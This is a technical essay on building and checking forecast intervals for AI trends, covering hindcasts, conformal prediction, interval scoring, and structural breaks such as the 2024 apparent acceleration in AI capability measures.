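Suppose a forecaster starts from the current value of log10 compute and adds the average of the last five yearly changes for each year ahead. In year 6, log10 compute is 24.0 and the average change is 0.65, so the forecast for year 8 is 25.3. If the actual value is 25.7, the forecaster records an error of 0.4 OOM at a horizon of two years.

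The rule has to stay fixed because a forecaster who tries several rules and keeps the most accurate one is partly selecting for luck, so that rule's past errors understate its future ones. Revised data cause a similar problem, because a database may now hold a corrected compute estimate for a 2020 model that nobody had in 2021.

The hindcasts should also involve the same kind of extrapolation as the real forecast. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) test their scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. For small language models trained on a collection of stories, the formula's typical error in log loss was 0.076 when they held out runs at random and 0.183 when they held out the runs with the most compute. An interval based on the random test would therefore have been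 less than half as wide as it should be. On the data behind DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, the error was instead larger for random runs (0.028) than for the largest ones (0.008).

### How the spread grows with the forecast horizon

The simplest model for the standard deviation of the errors is

σ(h) = σ1√h,

where h is the forecast horizon and σ1 is the standard deviation at one year. It is exact for a random walk with a known drift, while a drift estimated from m past changes gives the faster growth of √(h + h²/m) derived earlier.

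A more flexible model is σ(h) = σ1h^p, with p estimated from past forecast errors. Taking logarithms gives log σ = log σ1 + p log h, which is a dispersion regression of those errors with log h as the covariate. The half-width of the intervals calculated earlier for the example series grows between one and four years roughly as h to the power 0.13 for the trend line, 0.60 for the random walk with drift and 0.78 for the random walk with an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63.

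The choice matters little at one year but a great deal at longer horizons. Each row of this table starts from a 90% half-width of 0.60 OOM at one year.

| Growth of the spread | Half-width at four years | Half-width at eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.2 | 0.79 OOM | 0.91 OOM |
| Square root | 1.20 OOM | 1.70 OOM |
| Random walk, drift from eight changes | 1.39 OOM | 2.27 OOM |
| Power of 0.7 | 1.58 OOM | 2.57 OOM |

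With enough past errors, the forecaster can use separate quantiles at each horizon instead of choosing a curve. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of the four-year errors to the central forecast gives a 90% interval for four years ahead. This method allows for skew and heavy tails, but it gives no interval beyond the longest horizon in the hindcasts. The widths can also shrink at longer horizons by chance. Even if the spread grows with the square root of the horizon, a single three-year error is smaller than an independent one-year error in one case out of three.

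### Square-root scaling in mortality forecasts

Demography has much longer records. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) forecasts life expectancy by assuming that countries follow similar paths as their mortality falls. To test the method, Clark left out each of 48 countries in turn, learned the common path from the other 47, and forecast the missing country starting from dates about ten years apart. The forecasts reached up to 50 years ahead and produced 9,507 forecast errors.

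Clark turned these errors into intervals as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the average error at each forecast horizon, and subtract this bias from new forecasts.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the remaining errors at each horizon and divide it by √h. The median of the results is σ1.
3. Divide every remaining error by σ1√h and take the standard deviation of the results, κ.
4. Set the 95% interval to the corrected forecast plus or minus 1.96 × κ × σ1√h.

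If the square-root curve fitted at every horizon, κ would be close to 1. It was 1.487, so the errors at some horizons must have been much larger than the curve implied.

With this factor, the 95% intervals contained 94.9% of outcomes and the 80% intervals contained 89.3%. The 94.9% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because Clark used the same errors to choose κ and to measure coverage. A single factor did not fit both levels. Many errors were small and a few were very large, so a normal distribution with the right standard deviation gave an 80% interval that was too wide. Using separate quantiles for each nominal level would have avoided this.

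Clark considers the square-root curve a good approximation, but the average errors cast doubt on this. The table compares Clark's method with three others on the same 9,507 cases. Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah extrapolate each country's own trend, and pyBayesLife is Clark's version of the method behind the United Nations' projections. The last column gives the power of h that would connect the two averages, using the midpoint of each range.

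| Method | Mean absolute error, 1–5 years ahead | Mean absolute error, 26–50 years ahead | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's method | 2.98 years | 5.01 years | 0.2 |
| Lee–Carter | 1.47 years | 6.01 years | 0.6 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1.09 years | 6.79 years | 0.7 |
| pyBayesLife | 1.10 years | 7.13 years | 0.7 |

These errors include bias, so the powers are only a rough guide to the spread. Still, the errors of Clark's method grew by a factor of 1.7, while square-root growth would have given 3.6. Its intervals may therefore be too narrow for the first few years and too wide for later decades, and neither fault would show in the overall coverage. The differences between methods also show that how the spread grows depends on the forecasting rule as well as the series, so a forecaster can't apply a power estimated for one rule to another.

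It is also unclear whether the test used only data that a forecaster would have had at the time. Clark describes learning the common path from the other countries "using all available years", but the algorithm in the appendix stops at the forecast date. If the test included later years, it used information about medical progress that no forecaster could have had, and the errors are probably smaller than they would be in real forecasting.

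### How many errors a short series provides

A series of nine yearly values has eight changes. If a rule averages five changes, the first possible forecast is made in year 6 and the last one with a known outcome is made in year 8.

| Date of forecast | Errors at one year | Errors at two years | Errors at three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
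| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Even these six errors overlap. The three-year error contains the shocks of years 7, 8 and 9, each two-year error contains two of them, and each one-year error contains one. The six errors therefore come from only three new shocks and from drift estimates that share most of their data.

Three independent one-year errors would determine σ1 very poorly. If the errors were normal with no bias, a 90% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The power p is even less certain. If all six errors were independent, its maximum-likelihood estimate would have a standard error of about 0.66, too large to distinguish a constant spread from one that grows in proportion to the horizon. A four-year forecast would also require extrapolation, since the longest observed horizon is three years.

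A shorter window provides more past forecast errors. If the rule averages only two changes, the same series provides six errors at one year, five at two years, four at three and three at four. But the drift estimate in each forecast is then noisier. At three years, the variance of the error is 7.5K² instead of 4.8K², where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Dividing each error by √(h + h²/m), where h is the horizon in years and m is the number of changes averaged, corrects for this if the random-walk model is right. Without the correction, the intervals would be too wide for a final forecast that uses all eight changes.

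Monthly records would give about twelve times as many three-year forecast errors as annual records, but less than twelve times as much information, because consecutive errors would cover nearly the same three years.

### Pooling errors across series

Farmer and Lafond dealt with the shortage by pooling hindcasts from 53 technologies, rescaling each error by the shock size of its own series. Pooling makes it possible to estimate how quickly errors grow with the forecast horizon and how heavy their tails are, which isn't possible with one short series.

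Their approach assumes that the rescaled errors of all the series have the same distribution, and a forecaster who applies the results to AI compute assumes that its rescaled errors have that distribution too. The forecaster still has to estimate K for AI compute from its short history, and pooling the series doesn't make that estimate more precise unless the forecaster also assumes that technologies have similar values of K.

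Clark makes the stronger assumption that all 48 countries share one σ1, so a country with an unusually stable mortality trend gets the same interval width as one with frequent crises. The 94.9% coverage is an average across countries, and coverage for any single country may be quite different.

Pooled errors are also less informative if the series share shocks, as AI series probably do. Suppose ten series each have one forecast error in the same year, and misses (errors that fall outside their intervals) have a pairwise correlation of 0.3. The variance of the number of misses is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent errors, so the ten errors provide about as much evidence about coverage as 10 / 3.7 ≈ 2.7 independent ones.

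### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the ranking of past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal or any other particular distribution. The basic version has five steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the forecasting model to the training set only.
3. Predict each value in the calibration set and record the absolute error.
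4. Sort the n errors and find the one with rank k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1.
5. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it from the new forecast to get the limits.

Suppose the n calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. A poor model will have large errors and therefore wide intervals, but the coverage will still be right on average.

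Suppose the nine calibration errors are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.70 OOM. An 80% interval uses the eighth error and extends 0.46 OOM either side of the forecast. A 90% interval uses the ninth and extends 0.70 OOM. A 95% interval would need a tenth error. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) includes an extra error of infinite size in its rule, which makes the 95% interval infinitely wide.

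The interval is therefore finite only if k is at most n, which requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α. Some versions calibrate the upper and lower limits separately to allow for skew. Each limit is then allowed only half of the misses, so the forecaster needs about twice as many past errors to get a finite interval.

| Nominal level | Minimum errors, symmetric interval | Minimum errors, separate limits |
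|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |

The example series has three forecast errors at one year, two at two years and one at three, so the highest nominal levels with a finite symmetric interval are 75%, 67% and 50%. To get nine errors at four years with five-change windows, the series would need 18 yearly values, or 42 if the forecast periods were not to overlap.

The minimum number of errors also gives a very imprecise interval, because its width depends entirely on the largest error. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. With nine independent errors, there is a 13% chance that the interval covers less than 80% of future outcomes.

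The nominal level still applies to one date at a time. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) describe a version that covers a whole path. The forecaster divides the error at each horizon by the typical error at that horizon, then uses the largest result along each path as a single calibration error. A 90% band then needs at least nine complete past paths. They also warn that conformal intervals provide coverage but not calibrated probabilities for particular events, such as total growth over several years exceeding a threshold.

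### Exchangeability and extrapolation

Exchangeability usually fails for a time series. Wang and Hyndman point out that values depend on earlier values and that the process may change, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. They use calibration data that comes after the training data instead of splitting at random, which makes the test more realistic but doesn't restore the guarantee.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* uses split conformal prediction to set intervals for the loss of language models trained with more compute than any run in the data. On simulated data resembling results from Pythia, a family of open language models, nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares reached 61.3% joint coverage at scales beyond the calibration range. Conformal intervals, based on errors in log loss, reached 89.7% against a target of 90%.

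The 61.3% figure may exaggerate the effect of extrapolation. If joint coverage requires the outcomes at every held-out scale to fall inside their intervals, ten independent, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would achieve it only about 60% of the time. The researchers also call the least-squares intervals confidence intervals. If those intervals included only uncertainty about the fitted curve, they would miss many new observations even within the range of the data.

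Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also claim to prove that their method has valid coverage for any previously fitted scaling law "without distributional assumptions". But split conformal prediction assumes that the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, which is a condition on their joint distribution, even though it doesn't require a particular distribution. If the calibration runs are all smaller than the target run, nothing ensures that their errors are exchangeable with the target's.

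Coverage can fail when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Suppose the true relationship is a noiseless parabola, and a forecaster fits a straight line over four orders of magnitude of compute. The error two orders of magnitude beyond that range is 5.5 times the largest error within it, which occurs at the ends. Every conformal interval based on errors inside the range will therefore miss the outcome there, however many calibration runs the forecaster has. The simulation supports the method for the process that generated its data, but it can't establish coverage at compute scales where the scaling law may be wrong.

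Reweighting the calibration errors can help if large runs are rarer in the calibration data than among the runs to be forecast, but not if the calibration data contain no runs that large, because there are then no errors to reweight.

Bryant and Liu deal with extrapolation more directly by calibrating on errors from past extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the scaling law to the lowest 40% and predict the rest. They repeat this, raising the cutoff by 5 percentage points each time until it reaches 85%, and then take quantiles of all the errors. This replaces the original assumption with a more plausible one, that extrapolating from the full data is about as hard as the earlier extrapolations. A new bend in the curve would still make the intervals fail.

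Their procedure also counts the same runs repeatedly. For every 100 runs, the ten cuts produce 375 errors from only 60 different runs, and a run near the top appears up to ten times. The formula assumes that the 375 errors are exchangeable, but they can't be. Pooling errors from short and long extrapolations also gives every new forecast the same relative width. To make the width depend on distance, a forecaster would need to group the errors by distance from the cut, which leaves fewer errors for setting each width.

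Bryant and Liu tested their intervals on seven large training runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run used for fitting. Predictions from their formula were close to the observed losses, and the intervals were narrow. Chinchilla's formula overestimated the losses and had wider intervals. A factor of 5.4 is 0.73 OOM, or a little over a year of growth in training compute at recent rates, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts for several years ahead.

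They also warn against using a bootstrap of the fit instead, because it leaves out the scatter of new runs and any error in the shape of the curve.

### Adjusting the width as outcomes arrive

Online conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and instead correct the width after each outcome. Wang and Hyndman extend this idea to forecasts several periods ahead. Each forecast horizon has its own upper and lower thresholds, which are distances from the central forecast. For a threshold q that outcomes should exceed with probability α, the basic update is

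new q = old q + η × (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the latest outcome was beyond the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.05, one miss raises the threshold by 0.95η, and each hit lowers it by 0.05η. The threshold stays level on average only if one outcome in 20 is a miss.

The correction comes late because the error of a four-year forecast is unknown until four years have passed. The full method adds one term that grows if misses accumulate and another that predicts the next error. Wang and Hyndman predict that error from past errors at the same horizon and from the predicted errors at shorter horizons for forecasts made on the same date. The shorter-horizon errors are informative because forecasts made on one date tend to err in the same direction.

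In a test on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, using this dependence made the seven-day intervals 22% narrower on average, with coverage close to 90%. On monthly restaurant spending, ordinary split conformal intervals had coverage below 90% at horizons of eight months or more. The new method did better at those horizons. At eleven months it covered 88.7% of outcomes, compared with 85.7% for a simpler adaptive method tuned on the test data, but its intervals were 43% wider on average.

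Wang and Hyndman prove that, under certain conditions on the errors and the updates, long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the nominal level, even if the process changes. In n forecasts, coverage can fall short by at most

2 × (c × g(n) + h)/n,

where c × g(n) depends on how strongly the method reacts to accumulated misses. With ten forecasts four periods ahead, the delay alone contributes 2 × 4/10, or 80 percentage points. The guaranteed minimum for a 90% interval is then at most 10%, which is useless. With 1,000 forecasts, the delay contributes 0.8 points.

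The guarantee also applies only to the average over many dates, not to a particular forecast, such as one made today for 2030. Coverage may be poor for a while even if the long-run average is right. The method therefore suits series with frequent outcomes, such as electricity demand. A forecaster with yearly AI records could still use the basic update to widen intervals after a miss, but would have to choose the step size by judgement.

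### Scoring the intervals

Coverage alone isn't enough to judge a forecaster. Someone who gave an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time would have about 90% coverage. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes two aims of probabilistic forecasting: calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen, and sharpness, meaning that forecasts are precise enough to be informative. Scoring rules combine the two in one number.

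The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an interval with lower limit l, upper limit u and nominal level 1 − α, the score is

- u − l if the outcome y is inside
- u − l + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer limit) if it is outside.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so an outcome that falls 0.1 OOM outside the interval adds as much to the score as widening the interval by 2 OOM.

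The pinball loss, also called the quantile loss, is what quantile regression minimizes, and it scores each limit separately. Adding the two limits' losses and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than x, the CRPS is the integral over x of the squared difference between F(x) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. The score has the same units as the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

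As an illustration, suppose the two four-year forecasts for the example series have the same centre. The 90% half-width is 0.84 OOM for the trend line and 1.39 OOM for the random walk. For the CRPS, both forecasts are normal distributions, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.73 OOM respectively.

| Outcome | Interval score, trend line | Interval score, random walk | CRPS, trend line | CRPS, random walk |
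|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the centre | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 OOM above the centre | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the outcome is 0.16 OOM above the trend line's upper limit. The pinball loss is 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.152 for that limit and 0.05 × 1.84 = 0.092 for the lower one. Their sum is 0.244, and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score of 4.9. The narrow interval scores better if the outcome is within about 0.9 OOM of the centre, and the wide one scores better otherwise.

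On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the quantiles or distribution they believe, and so has no incentive to exaggerate or hide uncertainty. But a single outcome can easily favour the worse method. Scores also tend to be larger at long horizons, where errors are larger, so a simple average over all horizons would mostly reflect the longest ones. Forecasters should therefore compare methods at each horizon separately.

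### What ten forecasts can reveal

Suppose a forecaster has ten independent 90% intervals with known outcomes and wants to test whether their true coverage is 90%. The number of intervals that contain their outcomes follows a binomial distribution. If the forecaster rejects the claim of 90% coverage when six or fewer do, intervals with 90% coverage will fail the test about 1.3% of the time, but intervals with 70% coverage will fail it only about 35% of the time.

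| True coverage | Chance of six or fewer hits | Chance of seven or fewer hits | Chance of ten hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 35% |
| 80% | 12% | 32% | 11% |
| 70% | 35% | 62% | 2.8% |

If the test also rejected intervals with seven hits out of ten, it would detect 70% coverage more often, but it would then reject correct 90% intervals 7% of the time. Correct 90% intervals produce ten hits out of ten about a third of the time, so a perfect record is only weak evidence that the intervals are too wide.

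About 25 independent forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting that nominal 90% intervals actually cover only 70% of outcomes. In this test, the forecaster rejects the intervals if 19 or fewer of the 25 outcomes fall inside them, which would happen about 3% of the time if coverage really were 90%. Detecting a true coverage of 80% with similar reliability takes roughly 70 forecasts. For one series, collecting 25 four-year forecasts whose periods don't overlap would take a century.

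Forecasters can learn more from a few outcomes by dividing each error by the forecast standard deviation than by counting how many outcomes fell inside their intervals. If the intervals are correct and the errors are independent and normal, the squares of ten such ratios will average at least 2, twice the expected value, only about 3% of the time. This test depends on the assumed distribution, and a single extreme outcome can decide the result.

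## Structural breaks and how to allow for them

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series. The trend-line and random-walk formulas assume that no break will occur, and intervals based on past errors allow only for breaks like those in the hindcast period. Progress on several measures of AI capability appears to have sped up in 2024, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the earlier data still applies and how likely another change is.

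### How each kind of break affects an interval

A jump in level moves the series up or down once and leaves its growth rate unchanged. A change in growth rate changes the slope of the series from then on. A change in variance makes shocks larger or smaller without moving the expected path. A change of measuring instrument alters the recorded values even if the AI systems stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster fits the random walk with drift to the example series, and a break occurs immediately after the last value. The table gives the true coverage of the nominal 90% intervals.

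| Break after the last observation | 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead | 8 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Level jumps by 0.6 OOM | 48% | 81% | 87% |
| Growth rises by 0.3 OOM a year | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| Yearly shocks become twice as large | 64% | 69% | 73% |

A jump in level reduces coverage most at short horizons, where the interval is narrow. A change in growth rate matters most at long horizons, because its effect grows in proportion to the horizon while the interval widens more slowly. The trend-line interval is narrower, so breaks reduce its coverage more. If values scatter around a line and growth then rises by 0.3 OOM a year, the trend-line interval's coverage four years ahead is only about 21%.

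A jump already in the data also distorts the next fit. A permanent jump of 0.6 OOM in the last of the nine values raises the estimated drift enough to add 0.3 OOM of error to a four-year forecast.

A change of measuring instrument can look like any of the other breaks. For example, Costa's comparison of METR's two task suites implies that splicing them together could produce an apparent change in growth rate.

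### The apparent acceleration of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record ECI scores of 13 reasoning models and ten non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher in mid-September 2024, so the split involves both a jump in level and a change in growth rate.

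The same scores show how this would have affected an earlier forecast. Before September 2024, five models had set records, from GPT-4 at 126.2 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The trend-line formula applied to those five gives a 90% interval of 126 to 134 points for mid-December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, and 126 to 137 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Reasoning does not explain the whole miss, because GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, also scored about 3 points above its interval in February 2025. Any trend fitted to only five records with large measurement errors would have been unreliable.

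Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data and predicted the later values. They then added one observation to the early data and repeated the process. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error within six months of the cutoff.

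The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these measures. The fit showed a jump for reasoning models and a growth rate two to three times as high. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Its conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that interpolates between records so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

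WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not targeted. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, is easiest to apply. Capabilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

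In this study, the researchers left out one observation or a 10% block of days at a time to see which curves were close to the best. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. They did not use a formal statistical test.

METR's results also depend on the period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) compares doubling times for three starting dates and two versions of METR's task suite. The last column converts the newer doubling times into growth over two years.

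| Data from | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in two years, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | ×13 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | ×48 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | ×300 |

For data since 2023, METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which corresponds to growth of between 23 and 114 times in two years. The central estimates for the other two periods fall outside that range, so an interval calculated within one window leaves out much of the uncertainty about which window to use. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, a later METR fit, with data up to April 2026, gave doubling times of about 188 days for all data and 129 days for data since 2023.

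Part of the apparent acceleration came from METR's change of task suite. For data since 2023, the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time by 34 days, and starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened it by another 42. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The comparison isn't exact, because METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 earlier models and used the old suite's pre-2023 values for both sides.

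This quickly affected forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts for the end of 2026 that already seemed much too conservative a month later. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons may be a common measurement artefact, because developers and evaluators choose benchmarks in response to what current models can do. Both measures also draw heavily on programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. A forecaster who predicts the published score still has to allow for the acceleration, but one who predicts capability itself has less reason to extrapolate the faster rate.

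### Testing for a break

If the forecaster knows the break date from outside the data, the standard test fits one regression to the whole series and then separate regressions before and after that date. With n observations and p coefficients in each regression, the test statistic is

F = [(R − R1 − R2)/p] ÷ [(R1 + R2)/(n − 2p)],

where R is the sum of squared residuals from the single regression and R1 and R2 are the sums from the two separate ones. A large value means that splitting the data improves the fit by more than chance would usually explain. If only two observations follow the break, a line passes through both of them exactly, so R2 is zero and the recent data contribute nothing to the estimate of scatter.

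For a random walk, the forecaster can compare the average yearly change before and after the date. The table shows the chance that a 5% test of this difference detects faster growth in the example series, which has eight yearly changes and shocks of 0.3 OOM.

| Years since the break | Growth rises by 0.3 OOM a year | Growth doubles, from 0.65 to 1.3 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 40% |
| 2 | 18% | 60% |
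| 4 | 22% | 73% |

Even if the forecaster knew the date of the break, they would usually miss a change of 0.3 OOM a year in the growth rate, which is large enough to reduce the four-year interval's coverage to 57%. Finding no break when testing the end of a short series is therefore little reason to leave breaks out of the interval.

If the break date is unknown, the forecaster calculates the statistic for every possible date and takes the largest value. Searching many dates makes a large statistic more likely to occur by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold. For a single coefficient in a large sample, the 5% threshold is 3.8 for a date fixed in advance and about 9 for the largest value across dates in the middle 80% of the sample. The forecaster has to exclude dates near the ends because they leave few observations on one side. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reviews such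 tests and warns that the power of some falls towards zero as the break gets larger. This can happen if the forecaster estimates the noise assuming there was no break, because a large break then inflates the estimate.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses such a search. The researchers took 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. For each date, they fitted two line segments that meet at the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Repeating the search on resampled data gave 90% ranges of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one.

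Epoch AI compared the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters. The AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two segments, implying a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 9. That would be strong evidence for a break at a date fixed in advance, but it is close to the usual threshold when the date is found by searching the data. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because it assumes a large sample without a time trend, and record scores aren't independent. In resampled data, the two-segment model had the better AIC 90% of the time and did better on the stricter Bayesian criterion about 80% of the time. Epoch AI did not compare it with smooth exponential growth in this analysis, so a gradual acceleration could also explain why one straight line fits poorly.

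The estimated date of a break affects which explanations for it are plausible. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports a similar analysis of METR's record models, repeatedly refitting the break with 20% of the data points removed each time. The median date was late April 2024, and the middle 90% of dates ran from the beginning of 2023 to mid-May 2024. These dates are before the release of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, and several non-reasoning models are on the faster trend line. The automatic search in *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* chose March 2024 for the 50% time horizon, while Epoch AI put the change in METR's series in October 2024.

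Dividing models by type avoids searching for a break date, but researchers chose this division after they had seen the acceleration. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the category mixes two changes, because developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation used for answering over the same few months. If researchers choose both the break and its explanation after looking at the data, the test's nominal error rate no longer applies. Models released after the division was chosen are stronger evidence, because their scores couldn't have influenced the choice.

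Some methods suit recent breaks better. An ordinary cumulative-sum test adds up residuals from the start of the series, so noise from the earlier years can hide a late break. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020) proposes adding them up from the latest residual backwards. In its simulations, this had about as much power as the test based on the largest statistic, and one version can also monitor new data as they arrive. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) notes that fits close to the edge of the sample are imprecise and recommends bootstrap versions of the tests, which perform better in finite samples. Both methods are still limited by how little information one or two new observations contain.

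### How much history to use

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much old data to discard. Old observations bias the estimated growth rate towards its former value but reduce the noise in the estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann describe this trade-off between the bias and variance of forecast errors in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*. They later showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) that keeping some data from before the break can be optimal.

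*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives a simple case with 250 observations before a break in the average and 250 after it. An estimate from all 500 lies halfway between the old and new averages, so its squared bias is a quarter of the squared difference between them. A forecaster with 250 recent observations has little reason to accept that bias.

An AI series may have only two or three. Suppose the growth rate changed by Δ and the forecaster has observed k yearly changes since then. The forecaster estimates current growth by averaging the last w changes, where w is at least k. Of these, w − k come from before the break, so the bias has size Δ(w − k)/w. The noise contributes a variance of K²/w, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The mean squared error of the estimated growth rate is therefore

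K²/w + Δ²(w − k)²/w²,

which is smallest at

w = k ÷ (1 − K²/(2kΔ²)).

If K² is at least 2kΔ², the error keeps falling as the window grows, so the forecaster should use all the data. The table applies the formula to the example series two years after a break. It gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated growth rate, in OOM a year.

| True change in growth | Last 2 changes | Last 3 changes | Last 4 changes | All 8 changes |
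|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 OOM a year | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 OOM a year | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 OOM a year | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

For a small break, using all eight changes is best, even though six come from the old regime. For a break of 0.3 OOM a year, the best window includes one old observation. But the forecaster can't reliably tell which of two neighbouring rows applies, because the estimated size of the break has a standard error of 0.24 OOM a year. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) says more generally that the date of a recent break may be clear while its size is hard to estimate, and that no fully satisfactory method for choosing the window seems to exist.

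Automatic window selection works better with longer series. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that its method reduced forecast error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample when there was a break or a gradual drift, and lost little accuracy when the process was stable. With only two observations after a break, an algorithm has as little information to work with as a forecaster does.

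The forecaster can use different windows to estimate the growth rate and the noise. If both estimates use only the last two changes, the estimate of K has one degree of freedom and the 90% half-width at four years is 6.6 OOM, or a factor of almost four million. If K comes from all eight changes, with separate averages before and after the break, the half-width is 2.0 OOM. Using all eight changes assumes that the shocks didn't change size. A longer window for the noise also helps to avoid intervals that are too narrow after a quiet period, as happened in the financial crisis, when short estimation windows left out earlier turbulence.

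If growth changes often but by small amounts, discarding everything before a certain date makes less sense. Gradually reducing the weight of older observations, as exponential smoothing does, then gives a nearly optimal forecast.

### An allowance for future breaks

Even a perfect estimate of current growth doesn't account for future breaks. A forecaster can include them by treating shifts in the growth rate as random events. For example, the forecaster could assume that shifts occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that each permanently changes the growth rate by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation ω.

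1. A shift of size δ that occurs s years from now has τ − s years to act before the target date, so it moves the outcome by δ(τ − s).
2. The chance of a shift in a short period ds is λds, so shifts in that period contribute a variance of λω²(τ − s)²ds.
3. Adding up these contributions from s = 0 to s = τ gives λω²τ³/3.

The total variance for the random walk with drift becomes

K²(τ + τ²/m) + λω²τ³/3,

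where m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift.

If λ = 0.2, or one break every five years on average, and ω = 0.3 OOM a year, the new term is 0.006τ³. In the example series, it exceeds the random-walk variance after about five years. The half-widths below keep the earlier multiplier of 1.895, although the sum no longer follows Student's t distribution exactly.

| Forecast horizon | 90% half-width without breaks | 90% half-width with breaks |
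|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 OOM (×4.0) | 0.62 OOM (×4.2) |
| 2 years | 0.90 OOM (×7.9) | 0.99 OOM (×9.8) |
| 4 years | 1.39 OOM (×25) | 1.82 OOM (×66) |
| 8 years | 2.27 OOM (×190) | 4.03 OOM (×11,000) |

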